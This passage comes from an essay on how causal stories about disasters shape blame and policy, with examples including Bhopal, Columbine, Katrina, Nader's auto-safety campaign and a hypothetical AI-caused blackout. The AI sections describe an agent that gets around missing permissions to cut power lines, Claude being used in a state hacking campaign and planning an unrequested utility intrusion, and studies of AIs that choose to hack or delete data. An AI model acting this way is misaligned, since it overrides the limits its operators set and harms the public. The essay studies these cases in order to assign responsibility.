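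People also use causal stories to give someone the authority to fix the problem. Bad design calls for engineers and inspectors, while sabotage calls for the police and better locks. Professions can therefore have a stake in a causal story even when nobody is accusing them.

Finally, people use causal theories to build alliances among those harmed by the same agent. Some people in Bhopal breathed the gas in 1984, and others later drank groundwater contaminated by waste from the plant. If the company's carelessness caused both harms, the two groups have reason to campaign together. They have much less in common if a saboteur caused the gas leak, because the groundwater contamination had a different cause.

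Stone illustrated these uses with examples but did not test how often a story achieves what its tellers want. Still, these uses explain why a company might spend years disputing the cause of a disaster after it has paid compensation.

### Bhopal told four ways

In *Complexity and catastrophe*, Höpfl and Matilal put together an account of Bhopal from scholarly work, company web pages and campaigners' sites. They deliberately gave readers too little information to judge which parts were reliable, then warned that much of the supposed evidence was "dubious and perhaps spurious". They wanted to show how easily a tidy narrative of a disaster can be mistaken for an explanation. Their material, together with Hanley's, is enough to tell the story in four forms.

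In the accident version, water got into tank 610 during routine maintenance at around 9:30 p.m. Heat and pressure built up, and the gas burst out about three hours later. People who tell it this way emphasize how unlikely it was for a particular mistake, a leaking valve and a large stock of the chemical to coincide in the same place on the same night. Hanley notes that focusing on proximate causes encourages this reading, because it makes a disaster look unpredictable.

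Union Carbide attributes the disaster to sabotage. It cites an investigation by the engineering consultants Arthur D. Little, which it describes as independent and which concluded that someone must have deliberately connected a water hose to the tank. The company also stresses how much water went in. In Stone's terms, sabotage is an intentional cause, though perhaps only in part, since someone who wanted to ruin a batch of chemicals need not have meant to kill anybody. Identifying a saboteur helps a company deflect blame. *Responsibility as an Obstacle to Good Policy* observes that people tend to hold one party less responsible once they have identified another, even though both can be fully responsible for the same harm. Union Carbide's web pages also distance the company from the plant by avoiding the word "subsidiary" for the Indian firm that ran it, although Union Carbide held just over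 half of that firm's stock.

The negligence version depends mostly on the safety equipment that the operators had disabled to save money. Campaigners, citing documents from a later lawsuit, also say that Union Carbide had given its production process only a "limited trial run" before building the plant. By one account, senior staff knew about the build-up in the tank at least an hour before the gas escaped, but nobody sounded the siren for the neighbourhood until more than an hour after the leak began.

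The system-failure version starts years earlier. India wanted to save foreign currency by making its own pesticides, and Union Carbide built its plant on a site in the city zoned for light industry and commerce. Crop failures then left farmers too poor to buy pesticide, so by 1984 the plant was running at a quarter of its capacity. That July its managers were told to close it and prepare it for sale, but no buyer came forward and production continued. Local officials knew about gaps in its safety but feared losing a large employer. The central fact in this version is that so many protections were missing, switched off or too small at the same time, which is hard to explain by one person's actions that night.

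The four versions conflict less than they appear to. Everyone agrees that water entered the tank. The accident and sabotage versions differ on how it got there, and at most one can be true. The negligence version explains why the water killed thousands of people instead of just ruining a tank of chemicals. The system-failure version explains why a plant in that condition was operating beside a city at all. Most of the case for negligence would therefore hold even if sabotage were proven, since a plant that stores a lethal gas should be able to withstand one person with a hose. But a company that can keep the public arguing about sabotage will face fewer questions about the refrigeration.

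### Frames, legal findings and scientific explanations

A causal story is narrower than a frame, which is a way of presenting what an event was about. After September 11, according to Birkland, American leaders and the popular media mostly presented the hijackings as an attack on the country's values and seldom as a failure of aviation security. That frame made some causal stories easier to tell than others. A frame can also leave out causes, as when a newspaper covers a flood only as a story of heroic rescues.

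A legal finding is a court's decision, under its own rules of evidence, about the parties in front of it, and often no court makes one. After the Bhopal gas leak, the Indian government took over the victims' claims, sued Union Carbide for more than $3 billion and settled in 1989 for $470 million. The Supreme Court of India approved the settlement as "just, equitable and reasonable". The settlement did not establish how water had got into the tank, and the two sides continued to give different accounts.

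The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that people can use the idea of a cause to predict what will happen under given conditions, explain what has already happened, or determine how far an agent is responsible for an outcome. Safety scientists mostly want to predict and explain, while courts mostly want to determine responsibility. People who tell causal stories in politics usually explain and assign responsibility at the same time, so listeners who accept the explanation also accept a judgment about who is responsible. For example, "The operator failed to insert the safety device" is worded like a technical finding, but most people will hear it as an accusation.

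### Where an AI agent's act belongs

Stone's questions assume that any will behind a harmful act is human. Her table puts machines in one place if they carry out somebody's purpose and in another if they run amok. An AI agent that chooses its own steps towards a goal someone else set does not fit neatly into either.

An AI agent counts as a mechanical cause when a person uses it to do harm that the person wants. The Chinese state group that automated most of its hacking with Claude Code in 2025 is a clear case. Stone's definition covers things that humans have programmed or trained, but only if the training was meant to produce the consequences in question. If the electricity company's agent disconnects the wrong lines during a heatwave, it is not a mechanical cause, even though its developer trained it, because nobody trained it to do that or wanted it to.

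The harm was then unintended, which leaves accident or inadvertence. "The machine ran amok" fairly describes a relay that fails at random. It is much less convincing for a trained model, because the developer deliberately chose which behaviour to reward in training and the electricity company deliberately chose what the agent could control. The blackout was an unintended result of those choices, so the cause was inadvertent for both. Whether they were also negligent depends on what they knew. A developer would struggle to deny negligence if its own tests had shown the model taking drastic steps without checking and it had released the model unchanged.

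The agent itself could have acted intentionally. Suppose it looked for the lines, found that it lacked permission to switch them, got permission another way and then disconnected them. Most people would say it did so on purpose, and in a limited sense they would be right, because it chose its actions for their expected results and adapted when something blocked it. This does not show that it wanted people to die or understood that they might. It is also unclear how to hold the agent responsible, since it has no money to pay compensation and nobody knows what punishing it would mean. Even if the agent acted intentionally, that would not excuse anyone whose carelessness made the act possible.

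It makes sense to place each party's conduct in Stone's table separately. In the attack on Mexican government agencies, the attacker stole the records intentionally. Anthropic deliberately built and released Claude but did not want it used for theft, so Anthropic's part was an inadvertent cause. Claude's plan for getting into the water utility, which Dragos says nobody asked for, is harder to place because it served the attacker's general purpose but the attacker had not guided that step. It falls somewhere between a mechanical cause and an intentional one, and the table has no cell for it.

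For prevention, Hanley's idea of stability may be more useful than an argument about whether the agent had intentions. After the blackout, investigators could simulate the same model in other companies' control rooms, and other models in this one. If the model took similar drastic steps under many different operators and instructions, something in its training would be the more stable cause. If almost any capable model would have cut the power given those permissions and that ambiguous instruction, the deployment would be the more stable cause. The answer might be some of each. These tests would be hard to arrange because the developer has the model, the electricity company has the records, and each may expect the results to count against it.

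### How far evidence limits the stories

Investigators often do find out what happened, so causes are not just a matter of taste. When TWA Flight 800 exploded in 1996 soon after leaving New York, many people suspected a bomb like the one that had destroyed a Pan Am airliner over Lockerbie. The evidence did not fit a bomb, and investigators attributed the disaster to an explosion of fuel vapour in a nearly empty tank.

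The same case shows that evidence can rule out one causal story without deciding between others. Birkland notes that aviation specialists already knew about this kind of explosion, and that the early designers of the Boeing 747 had given some thought to a system to fill the tanks with inert gas. The investigation ruled out a bomber, but people could still describe the crash as a freak explosion or as the result of a design decision made decades before, and both descriptions are true. Similarly, lax regulation of tankers, a crew's inattention one day and the country's appetite for oil all contributed to the Exxon Valdez spill, and more facts about the ship's course would not settle which to put first.

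In his 2019 paper, Birkland argues that his earlier books were wrong to assume, more or less openly, that an event at a definite time and place would bring in information about causes and so leave fewer plausible stories. People pay more attention after a disaster and look for more information, but neither makes the event less ambiguous. A big enough event also becomes a symbol over time, and groups can then give it whatever meaning suits their aims.

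September 11 is his main example of an event that did not narrow the debate. The hijackers carried box cutters and sprays through airport security and got through cockpit doors that did not lock. Congress dealt with passenger screening and cockpit doors, but the attacks also revived many other proposals, including better bomb detection and tighter controls on airport workers, and most of these were older than the attacks. The official commission mostly criticized the FBI and the CIA and paid less attention to airport security. Anthrax attacks a few weeks later, apparently connected to the hijackings only by timing, made it even harder to say what the problem was.

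The shooting at Columbine High School in 1999 produced an even wider range of explanations. People blamed guns, violent games and music, lax parents, communities that failed to engage their young people, and a shortage of money for prevention programmes. Birkland and Regina Lawrence found that the explanations in the news and in the Congressional Record were much alike. The laws that followed reflected only a few of them, mainly because Congress lacked the power or the votes to act on the rest.

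Birkland is persuasive about what these events meant, but the facts were much less in doubt. Few people questioned who had hijacked the planes or who had fired the guns. People disagreed about which of many known conditions to treat as the problem, which is causal selection again. The evidence is also limited, because Birkland used cases he had already studied, all famous and bitterly contested, and he labelled the paper a work in progress. His original statistical models left out what people said about a disaster's causes, so they cannot settle the matter. There may well be less to argue about after a routine industrial accident with one obvious technical fault.

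An event does not settle which of its causes matters most, but evidence can show that a particular causal story is false, sometimes quickly. Several true stories usually remain, and Birkland thinks this has advantages because some ambiguity gives opponents room to compromise. When the meaning of an event is too clear, people who prefer the existing rules may resist harder, which is how he interprets the politics of American school shootings.

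He also predicts that causal stories will multiply in the first days, when everyone with a favourite remedy tries to attach it to the event, and then become fewer. Some disappear because they imply remedies that the constitution forbids or that no majority would support. Others fade because defenders of the existing rules only have to wait until the urgency passes. A story can therefore drop out of the debate without anyone having shown that it was false.

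## Blame: who is held at fault, and why

The third step of the argument is that the story people accept about a disaster determines whom they blame, not just whom they see as a cause. But people might instead blame someone first for another reason, such as party loyalty, and then accept whichever story fits.

### Four meanings of "responsible"

*Unravelling responsibility for AI* (Porter, Ryan and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes four things people may mean when they call someone responsible for an accident. It builds on a scheme by the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart.

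An actor is causally responsible if it was one of the causes, however minor. Porter and colleagues suggest testing whether the actor's contribution was a necessary part of a set of conditions that together were enough to cause the harm. In the blackout example, the control-room employee's instruction passes if it was enough to cut the power when combined with the agent's permissions and the model's tendency to take drastic steps, and those other conditions would not have been enough without it. The developer's training choices and the electricity company's decision about permissions pass in the same way. The test deliberately does not determine which cause mattered most.

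Role responsibility means the tasks and duties that come with a position. The electricity company has a duty to run its network safely whether or not anything goes wrong. Some roles include unrealistic duties, such as having to take over instantly from a self-driving car.

Legal liability means the law can make an actor pay or punish it. To win a negligence case, a victim must show that the defendant owed a duty of care, breached it, and so caused harm that the duty covered. Liability does not always require fault. An employer may have to pay for a wrong its employee committed, even if the employer did nothing wrong itself.

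Moral responsibility, the closest of the four to blame, requires that the actor caused the harm voluntarily and could reasonably have foreseen it. If the actor also failed in a duty, or took less care than others could expect, it deserves resentment and demands for an apology.

Causing a harm is necessary for deserving blame but not sufficient. People easily forget the difference. NHS England, which runs the health service there, advises those who investigate patient safety incidents not to use the word "cause" because people associate it so strongly with blame.

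In this scheme an AI system can cause harm and have tasks, but it cannot have legal or moral duties. No legal system treats it as a person, and Porter and colleagues hold that it is not a moral agent because it cannot choose to act differently. Their conditions describe when an actor deserves blame, and researchers have tested whether ordinary people follow them, using both real and invented disasters.

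### Party labels and job titles after Hurricane Katrina

After Hurricane Katrina flooded New Orleans in 2005, people criticized the city, state and federal governments. The political scientists Neil Malhotra and Alexander Kuo used the disaster to study how people assign blame when several officials could plausibly be at fault. They surveyed a nationally representative sample of 397 American adults online in May 2006, according to *Assigning Blame* (2006), a summary by the research consortium START.

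In a 2008 study, Malhotra and Kuo asked respondents to rank seven officials by how much blame each deserved for the deaths and damage. Some saw the officials' parties, some saw their job titles, and some saw both. They reported that party labels led people to blame officials of the opposite party, while job titles led to more principled judgements.

The officials and the hurricane were the same for everyone, so the labels must have made the difference. People can learn from a job title what an official was supposed to do, which is a legitimate part of explaining what went wrong, but they can learn almost nothing about that from a party label. *Partisan Bias in Blame Attribution* (Healy, Kuo and Malhotra, 2014) reports a similar experiment about the September 11 attacks and points out that a politician's party may be a useful guide to policies but is a poor guide to how well someone handled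 a crisis.

People who agree on the facts can still assign blame along party lines. Graham and Singh report in *An Outbreak of Selective Attribution* that, from the first weeks of the COVID-19 pandemic, Americans who saw events in much the same way still tended to credit their own party for good developments and blame the other party for bad ones. *The Policy Blame Game*, which used a survey in 48 states, found that the more people opposed a pandemic measure, the more likely they were to blame whichever level of government the other party led.

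### Guns, television and parents after Columbine

Haider-Markel and Joslyn (2001), in *Gun Policy, Opinion, Tragedy, and Blame Attribution*, tested whether suggesting a cause changes whom people blame. Two students killed thirteen people at Columbine High School in April 1999. Within a month, the researchers surveyed 490 adults in Kansas by telephone and asked who or what was most to blame. One group heard only the question. Another was first told that many people blamed weak gun laws, and a third that many blamed violence on television, in films and in video games.

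| Most to blame | No suggestion | Gun laws suggested | Media violence suggested |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Parents or family | 40.5% | 45.0% | 47.5% |
| The killers themselves, or mental illness | 17.6% | 7.5% | 9.5% |
| Violence in the media | 8.8% | 6.9% | 25.9% |
| Guns or weak gun control | 3.4% | 16.9% | 1.3% |

A one-sentence suggestion about gun laws made people about five times as likely to blame guns, and one about the media made them about three times as likely to blame the media. Each suggestion also roughly halved the share who blamed the killers or mental illness. But every group blamed parents most often, and five out of six people who heard the suggestion about gun laws still blamed something other than guns. Some of those who did blame guns may just have repeated what the interviewer had said.

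Haider-Markel and Joslyn concluded that suggestions mainly work on people already inclined to accept them, because Democrats responded to the suggestion about guns and Republicans to the one about the media. Their figures support this less well than it seems, because the estimated effect of the media suggestion was about as large for Democrats as for Republicans. The estimate for Democrats was less certain, so it did not reach statistical significance.

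Politicians and the public also blamed different things. In a Gallup poll days after the shooting, 20 per cent of respondents blamed the killers' parents and families, and 1 per cent blamed guns. In Congress, Democrats talked about gun laws and Republicans about violent entertainment, and each party already had proposals on its subject. The third step assumes the public and officials will accept the same story, but after Columbine they did not.

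The way news is presented can also affect whom people blame. In work published in 1990 and 1991, the political scientist Shanto Iyengar compared news stories about particular people with stories about general trends. Stories about individuals led viewers to hold individuals responsible for social problems. After a report on one poor family, for instance, viewers were more likely to blame the poor for poverty than after a report on poverty in general. Journalists nearly always cover a disaster as a single event, so early coverage of the blackout might draw attention to the employee who typed the instruction and away from the way utilities buy and test AI. Iyengar studied long-running social problems, though, and coverage of a sudden disaster may have a different effect.

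### How officials and firms avoid blame

The political scientist Kent Weaver argued in 1986 that politicians usually care more about avoiding blame than about winning credit, because voters react more strongly to losses than to gains. After a disaster, an official can say that nobody could have foreseen it, or that preventing it was someone else's job. President George W. Bush tried both after Katrina, describing the failure of the levees as unforeseeable and pointing to mistakes by state and city officials. *Blame Management* (2010) concludes that these attempts only made things worse for him and that he received most of the blame.

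Maestas, Atkeson and colleagues (2008) found in *Shifting the Blame* that national politicians did succeed in presenting the poor response as the state government's fault, though how well this worked depended on people's existing views. Both findings could be right, because someone can come to believe that Louisiana's government failed and still blame the president more, partly for making excuses. An official who gets others blamed may still be blamed too.

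Shifting the blame may also leave people's policy views unchanged. PsyPost, a psychology news site, describes a 2024 experiment with 3,000 American adults on how Republican leaders respond to mass shootings. Blaming the shootings on mental illness and crime did not change opinion on gun reform. That could still suit a politician who opposes reform and only wants to keep supporters from changing their minds.

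Companies do much the same when their AI causes harm. Richards and colleagues found that firms often commented only when journalists or regulators asked, and often blamed a third party or the customer. When *Sports Illustrated* was accused of publishing AI-generated articles under invented authors' names, its publisher said an outside supplier had assured it that humans wrote them. When a model for predicting sepsis made far more errors in a hospital than its developer had advertised, the developer's spokesperson said customers could adjust the model to their own practice. Both statements may have been true. In the sepsis case the developer blamed the deployer, as a lab probably would after a larger disaster.

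About 97 per cent of the reports that the database's editors had tagged as responses were not official responses from a developer or deployer. The few official responses came when the company could hardly deny what had happened, such as after Microsoft's chatbot Tay posted racist messages within a day of its release. These companies promised to learn from their mistakes but gave no details of what they had learned.

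Richards and colleagues also found tentative signs that a company's response depends on who was harmed. Microsoft gave the public a blog post after Tay, but it opened an official investigation within a month when one of its products harmed an organization. A company's response seems to depend partly on whether the victim can make trouble for it, so a lack of response is poor evidence that nobody blamed the company.

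### The moral crumple zone

Sometimes most of the blame goes to a person who could do little to prevent the harm. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) introduced the term "moral crumple zone" for this pattern, based on a study of several well-known accidents with automated systems and the news coverage of them. The front of a car crumples in a crash to protect the driver, but a moral crumple zone protects the technology at the expense of the nearest human operator, according to EPIC, an organization for ethnographers that hosted a talk by Elish.

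In March 2018 a self-driving Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg in Tempe, Arizona. A safety driver sat behind the wheel to take over if the car made a mistake. Macrae studied the crash and found that many of the risks lay in the technology and the organization behind it. But Porter and colleagues recount that only the safety driver carried criminal liability. She pleaded guilty to endangerment, and prosecutors did not charge Uber's self-driving division despite well-documented engineering failures.

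Porter and colleagues accept that the safety driver had been negligent and so deserved some blame, but they object that she alone was criminally liable when others had contributed too. Criminal law may partly explain this, because it usually requires a guilty state of mind as well as a harmful act. A guilty state of mind is easier to prove for one person in a car than for a company whose decisions involved many people over several years.

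Doctors who follow an AI system's advice on treatment face a similar risk. If the advice is wrong, the doctor may carry all the legal liability, because the operator closest to the harm is often the easiest person to sue. Researchers call someone who absorbs liability in this way a liability sink. In the blackout, the control-room employee would be the most likely liability sink.

### How people divide blame when an AI does harm

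In *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (Carro and Lagnado, 2026), people often blamed the AI more than the nearest human, whereas the moral crumple zone would suggest that they blame the human and let the machine off. British and American participants read about an AI system that hacked into bank accounts, then rated how much each party was to blame on separate scales from 0 to 100. The researchers varied how much the AI had decided for itself.

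| What happened | Blame on the user | Blame on the AI |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The user told the AI to make money by hacking | 87 | 47 |
| The user told the AI to make money, and it chose hacking | 50 | 74 |
| The AI chose both the goal and the hacking | 49 | 73 |

The AI carried out the same theft each time. Only the account of who had chosen the method or the goal changed, and that change reversed the order of blame. This is good evidence for the third step, at least when readers have no reason to favour anyone and the researchers tell them exactly what happened.

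Participants put more blame on a human in the same position. In another version, an AI told a person to make money and the person decided to hack. Participants rated the person's blame at about 94 and the AI's at about 25. Carro and Lagnado think this is because people see humans as freer to refuse or to choose another way.

They then added the developer. In one version, the company's tests had shown that the AI could attack banks, but it released the system anyway to beat its competitors. In another, the company had not run the tests. Participants saw the developer as a major cause in both. Adding a careless developer lowered the ratings for the user, most clearly when the AI had chosen to hack, but hardly changed those for the AI. Participants judged the developer about as harshly for skipping the tests as for ignoring their results. On Stone's account, ignoring a known danger should attract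 more blame because it looks closer to intent, but the two versions also differed in what the user had asked for.

Participants also blamed the user less when the AI was described as two pieces of software, a language model that planned the theft and a separate tool that carried it out. When the AI had chosen to hack, the user's blame rating was 28, compared with 50 when the AI was a single system. Participants could have given everyone 100, so blaming the software more did not require blaming the user less. They blamed the tool (79) somewhat more than the model (70). This hints that people might blame the deployer more than the lab, since a lab often supplies the model and another company builds the tool around it, but participants were rating software rather than companies.

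An AI cannot pay for the harm it causes, so Nguyen, Xu and colleagues studied whom people blame when they have to put the blame elsewhere, in *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* (2026). They recruited 199 Americans to act as jurors in invented cases of accidental harm, including one in which an AI deleted a business's data. Each juror read two cases and divided the fault in each among the victim, the company that deployed the AI, the user and the AI itself.

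About 36 per cent of the jurors gave the AI some fault in at least one case. Jurors did so in nearly 40 per cent of answers about the two cases in which the deployer had contributed to the harm, and in 16 and 10 per cent of answers about the other two. Some jurors blamed the AI partly as a way of criticizing the company behind it. One reasoned that the AI could delete files only because the deployer's settings allowed it. But another gave the AI 65 per cent of the fault and did not blame the company separately, because the company had not been directly involved in the deletion.

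The researchers then explained that an AI system is not a legal person and asked the jurors to divide the fault again without it. In a case about a leaked manuscript, three jurors had started with the same answer: 10 per cent for the victim, 40 for the deployer, 35 for the user and 15 for the AI. One moved the AI's whole share to the deployer. Another scaled up the other three shares in proportion. The third assigned 25 per cent to the victim, 30 to the deployer and 45 to the user, so the company that deployed the AI bore less of the fault than it had before the AI was excluded.

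Nguyen and colleagues call this blame leakage. In 71 of the 97 answers that had blamed the AI, jurors moved some blame to the victim or the user when the deployer could have absorbed it. That count includes jurors who only scaled up the shares; by a stricter measure that excludes them, 26 of 95 answers showed leakage. The numbers are small, and the jurors did not deliberate together. Still, the results suggest how a moral crumple zone could form even among people who start by blaming the AI.

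Nguyen and colleagues review earlier research with mixed findings on whether people judge machines more harshly than humans. In one experiment on self-driving cars, participants blamed the automated driver less than the human driver when both had made mistakes, but in another, participants blamed automated drivers more. Lima and colleagues found that people held both developers and users responsible for harm by machines but expected developers to pay more, so the party people blame most may not be the one they think should pay.

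None of these experiments asked people to choose between a developer and a separate deployer. Nguyen and colleagues left the developer out because two companies can agree by contract how to share the cost of a failure. That is reasonable if the only question is who pays, but such a contract doesn't settle which company a legislature should regulate.

### What polls say

In August 2026, after reports that AI systems under test had broken into other organizations' computers, YouGov asked the British public who bore the most responsibility for such incidents. Fifty-six per cent chose the company that "built and deployed" the system. Another 14 per cent chose the individual researchers or engineers, 8 per cent the government or regulators, and 7 per cent the company whose computers the AI had entered. Most of the rest did not know. People of all ages were about equally likely to blame the AI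 company, though those over 65 were more likely than others to blame the researchers or engineers.

The wording suited these incidents because the companies were testing their own systems. But it merges the developer and the deployer, so the poll cannot show which of them people would blame if a lab had trained the model and an electricity company had deployed it. The reported answers also did not include a user. A large majority of those with an opinion blamed a company rather than its individual staff, so the poll gives no sign that the British public would treat an engineer as a moral crumple zone.

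People blame some companies connected with an AI harm more than others. Verasight's *Few Americans think platforms are responsible for AI content* (2026) reports that when 1,000 American adults ranked four parties by their responsibility for harmful political content made by AI, only 12 per cent put the platform first. A platform that hosts such content may have had no part in making it, so this result is weak evidence of how much people would blame a company that gives an AI agent control of its equipment.

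### California's ban on blaming the AI

A company might try to avoid liability by arguing that its AI acted on its own. Air Canada came close to this after its chatbot told a customer, Jake Moffatt, in 2022 that he could book a flight to his grandmother's funeral and claim a discount afterwards. The airline refused the discount. Before a tribunal in British Columbia, it blamed the chatbot, which it argued was, in the tribunal's words, "a separate legal entity that is responsible for its own actions". It also blamed Moffatt for not following a link to the correct policy. The tribunal rejected the airline's case and ordered it to pay him $812.

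Since January 2026, a California law known as AB 316 has barred civil defendants from arguing in their defence that an AI system caused the alleged harm autonomously. It applies to defendants who developed, modified or used the system. *Governor signs bill that will help ensure accountability for AI harm* (2025), a statement from the office of the bill's author, Maggy Krell, mentions cases in which AI had coaxed children into self-harm or suicide. LegiScan's *CA AB316* (2025) records a final vote of 78 to 0 in the state Assembly.

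The ban was largely a precaution. The California Senate Rules Committee's analysis, *AB 316* (2025), identified no defendant who had used the argument successfully. The technology trade group TechNet and the California Chamber of Commerce objected that courts might read the bill as excluding any evidence about how an AI system had behaved. The final text, in FindLaw's *California Code, Civil Code*, lets defendants present evidence about what caused the harm, whether they could have foreseen it, and whether any other person or company was at fault. The law firm Baker Botts calls the ban "narrow but targeted".

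After the blackout, a lab could not tell a California court that its model had acted alone. It could still blame the electricity company, the electricity company could blame the lab, and either could blame the employee. Because the law rules out the only account in which no person or company is at fault, it gives defendants more reason to blame each other. It also does not prevent the leakage that Nguyen and colleagues found, since jurors who are not allowed to count the AI's fault can still shift it to the user or the victim. Nor does the law restrict what a company tells journalists and politicians about its AI.

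Colorado's 2026 law on automated decisions, which Nguyen and colleagues cite, requires courts in certain discrimination cases to divide fault between developers and deployers according to how much each was to blame. Courts there may therefore have to compare the blame of developers and deployers, which the experiments and polls did not do.

### Whether the story or the blame comes first

The experiments that best support the third step left out most of the complications of a real disaster. Carro and Lagnado gave participants a single account, which stated who had chosen to hack. After a real disaster, people hear several accounts at once, often from parties they already like or distrust.

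Existing commitments can affect which causes people accept. After the Sandy Hook school shooting in 2012, Joslyn and Haider-Markel analysed national polls with more than 2,000 respondents. WBGO (2017), a public radio station, reports that people without guns often blamed mass shootings on how easy guns were to get, while gun owners did not. The owners had their guns before they heard any explanation of the shooting. They may have picked an explanation to protect themselves, or they may have applied a long-held belief that guns do not cause such violence.

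Nguyen and colleagues came closer to observing people change a story to fit a verdict. In the last part of their experiment, they taught jurors how the law would turn percentages of fault into money. Some learned, for example, that a victim with any fault at all would receive nothing. Few jurors then changed their percentages enough to alter such an outcome. Those who did tended to justify the change with a new argument or a new assumption about the facts, and they did not mention the rule or the money. Some may have sincerely reconsidered, but if the money influenced them, their explanations would not have revealed it.

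The causal story people hear probably influences blame most when they have no side to take. Few people are loyal to an AI lab or an electricity company in the way they are to a political party. But they may have general attitudes to companies. Research by Hans, which Nguyen and colleagues cite, found that jurors held corporations to a higher standard than individuals but were also suspicious of injured people who sued. Such attitudes could affect how people divide blame between a company and a user. They would matter much less when people choose between two companies, so the account people hear could matter most in a dispute between a lab and a deployer. That would change if the political parties took sides, and partisan blame over COVID-19 appeared within a few weeks.

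## From cause to remedy: how a story points to a policy instrument

People who agree on whom to blame for a disaster still have to decide what to do about it. If a drunken captain wrecks an oil tanker, a government could jail the captain, test every captain for alcohol, make tanker owners pay for spills, or require ships that leak less when they hit a rock. The fourth step of the argument is that the choice among these options depends on the accepted causal story and the blame that comes with it. *Establishing Causality*, a policy textbook from Maricopa Community Colleges, similarly advises that people can use a causal story to persuade policymakers to adopt a specific solution.

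### The usual pairings

Each policy instrument works only under certain conditions. A fine can deter people who are able to behave differently, so it has no effect on a natural event such as a hurricane. Each type of causal story therefore has some instruments that suit it.

| Accepted story | Usual instruments | Reason for the link |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Accident | Relief payments, insurance, preparedness | Nobody could have prevented the event, so the government can only share the cost and limit the damage next time |
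| Negligence | Liability, safety standards, inspection | Someone could have taken more care, and the prospect of paying or of failing an inspection gives them a reason to |
| Intent | Criminal law, sanctions, access controls | Someone chose to do harm, so the government can punish or deter that person, or keep dangerous things out of reach |
| System failure | Reorganisation, incident reporting, audits, limits on the technology | No single party could see or control the whole, so the government changes how the parts work together or allows less of the activity |

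Some of these tendencies are stronger than others. Intent is closely tied to criminal law because most serious crimes require a guilty state of mind. Negligence is less closely tied to liability, since a legislature can make a company pay without proof of fault, simply to compensate the victims. System failure is the least tied to any one remedy, because it fits both a reporting scheme, which would barely affect an industry, and a ban, which might end it.

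An instrument also doesn't have to act on the cause the story singles out. Sprinklers limit a warehouse fire whether it began with a stray spark or an arsonist. If enough remedies work this way, governments can choose them under almost any story, and the link between story and instrument weakens.

### From bad drivers to unsafe cars

Until the 1960s, Americans who wanted fewer road deaths concentrated on roads and drivers. *A Moment in Time* (Weingroff, 2021), a history for the Federal Highway Administration, describes how the car industry supported this work for decades while making cars bigger, more powerful and faster. When a car that Ford advertised on its safety features in 1956 did not sell, the industry concluded that safety was bad for business. Safety campaigners often called the driver "the nut behind the wheel", a story that pointed to training, slogans and traffic police as remedies.

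In November 1965 the lawyer Ralph Nader published *Unsafe at Any Speed*, which blamed manufacturers for selling cars they could have made safer. According to the University of Delaware, the big carmakers at first responded by blaming driver error and poor roads.

Nader did not need to prove them wrong, because a crash involves two collisions, one when the car hits something and another when the people inside hit the car's interior. A drunk or distracted driver may cause the first, but the car's design strongly affects who survives the second. Nader told a Senate subcommittee in February 1966 that people who make mistakes should have "a second line of defense", a car built to protect them in a crash. He argued that this should be the first priority because it was the part of the problem most under human control and the improvement that would last longest. Leveson reasoned similarly about Bhopal,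 arguing that workers will always make some mistakes, so the plant has to be able to withstand them.

Nader changed the question from why cars crash to why crashes kill people. The carmakers had a good case on the original question. Mashaw and Harfst's *From Command and Control to Collaboration and Deference* cites a 2008 federal study that attributed about 95 per cent of accidents to driver error or road conditions and only 2.4 per cent to the vehicle. A new causal story can lead to a new remedy even if the old story is still true.

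The Senate passed the vehicle safety bill by 76 votes to 0 in June 1966, the House passed its version by 317 to 0 in August, and President Lyndon Johnson signed the law in September. The law gave a new federal agency the power to set safety standards for every new car. *Automotive News*, a trade newspaper, called it much stronger than anyone could have imagined fifteen months earlier. This is good evidence for the fourth step, because vehicle standards suit a story about careless manufacturers, and the federal government had been unwilling to tell carmakers what to do when most people blamed drivers.

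But a scandal also helped the bill. General Motors had hired private detectives to find something discreditable about Nader, and they asked his friends and relatives why he was unmarried. When two men followed Nader into a Senate office building, the subcommittee's chief counsel told its chairman, "I think a strong auto safety bill has been passed." The head of General Motors had to apologise at a nationally televised hearing. The company's treatment of Nader was a deliberate wrong, but it had nothing to do with why people were dying on the roads. Nobody can now say how many votes came from Nader's explanation and how many from anger at General Motors.

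On the same day, Johnson also signed a companion law that set up a national framework for state safety programmes, the remedy that followed from the older story. He admitted at the ceremony that nobody knew for certain whether more accidents came from faulty brakes, soft road shoulders, drunk drivers or deer. Congress had agreed on what to do almost unanimously, without a shared view of what caused most crashes.

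### How standards gave way to recalls

The 1966 law also let the agency, now called the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, oversee recalls of defective cars. Mashaw and Harfst describe this power as "almost an afterthought," because everyone knew that faulty equipment caused very few accidents. But by the mid-1980s the agency had largely stopped writing new standards and was mostly overseeing recalls.

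One reason was the courts, where the agency lost six of the ten cases over its rules between 1968 and 1978. Judges wanted real-world evidence that a safety technology was practicable, which was hard to supply for technology that manufacturers had not yet adopted. The same courts made recalls easy by requiring the agency to show only that a part important to safety had failed more than a trivial number of times, not that the failures had hurt anyone.

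Another reason was opposition from drivers. Many cars of the 1974 model year had an ignition interlock, which kept the engine from starting until people fastened their seat belts. Supporters estimated that interlocks might save ten thousand lives a year. Motorists hated them and complained to Congress, which prohibited the agency from requiring interlocks, or any seat belt buzzer that lasted more than eight seconds. The same amendments strengthened the agency's power to order recalls.

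The agency turned to recalls without any change in people's beliefs about why crashes kill. Recalls suited the evidence less well than general rules did, since manufacturing defects cause at most 1 per cent of accidents, according to the best studies Mashaw and Harfst could find. They attribute the change to a legal culture that distrusts general restrictions imposed in advance but accepts punishment and compensation after somebody has failed to meet a standard. Causal stories may still have contributed, because a recall involves a particular company and faulty part, and it is easier to tell a story of negligence about an exploding airbag than about the average dashboard.

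Even if a remedy succeeded, that would not show that the causal story behind it was right. In a 2016 Common Dreams article, Nader credited the federal programme with reducing deaths from 5.50 per 100 million vehicle miles in 1966 to 1.07 in 2014. Mashaw and Harfst reply that the agency's own research suggests much of the improvement would have happened without the new safety technology.

### The drunken captain and the double hull

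The Exxon Valdez ran onto Bligh Reef just after midnight on 24 March 1989 and spilled 10.8 million gallons of oil. A student summary on MIT OpenCourseWare says that Exxon first blamed ice floes, which would have made the spill an act of God. The story of a drunken captain became much better known. Prosecutors charged Captain Joseph Hazelwood with operating the ship while drunk, and The Christian Science Monitor's *Alaska Spill Probe Concludes* reports that he had left in charge a third mate who he knew was not certified to pilot the ship there.

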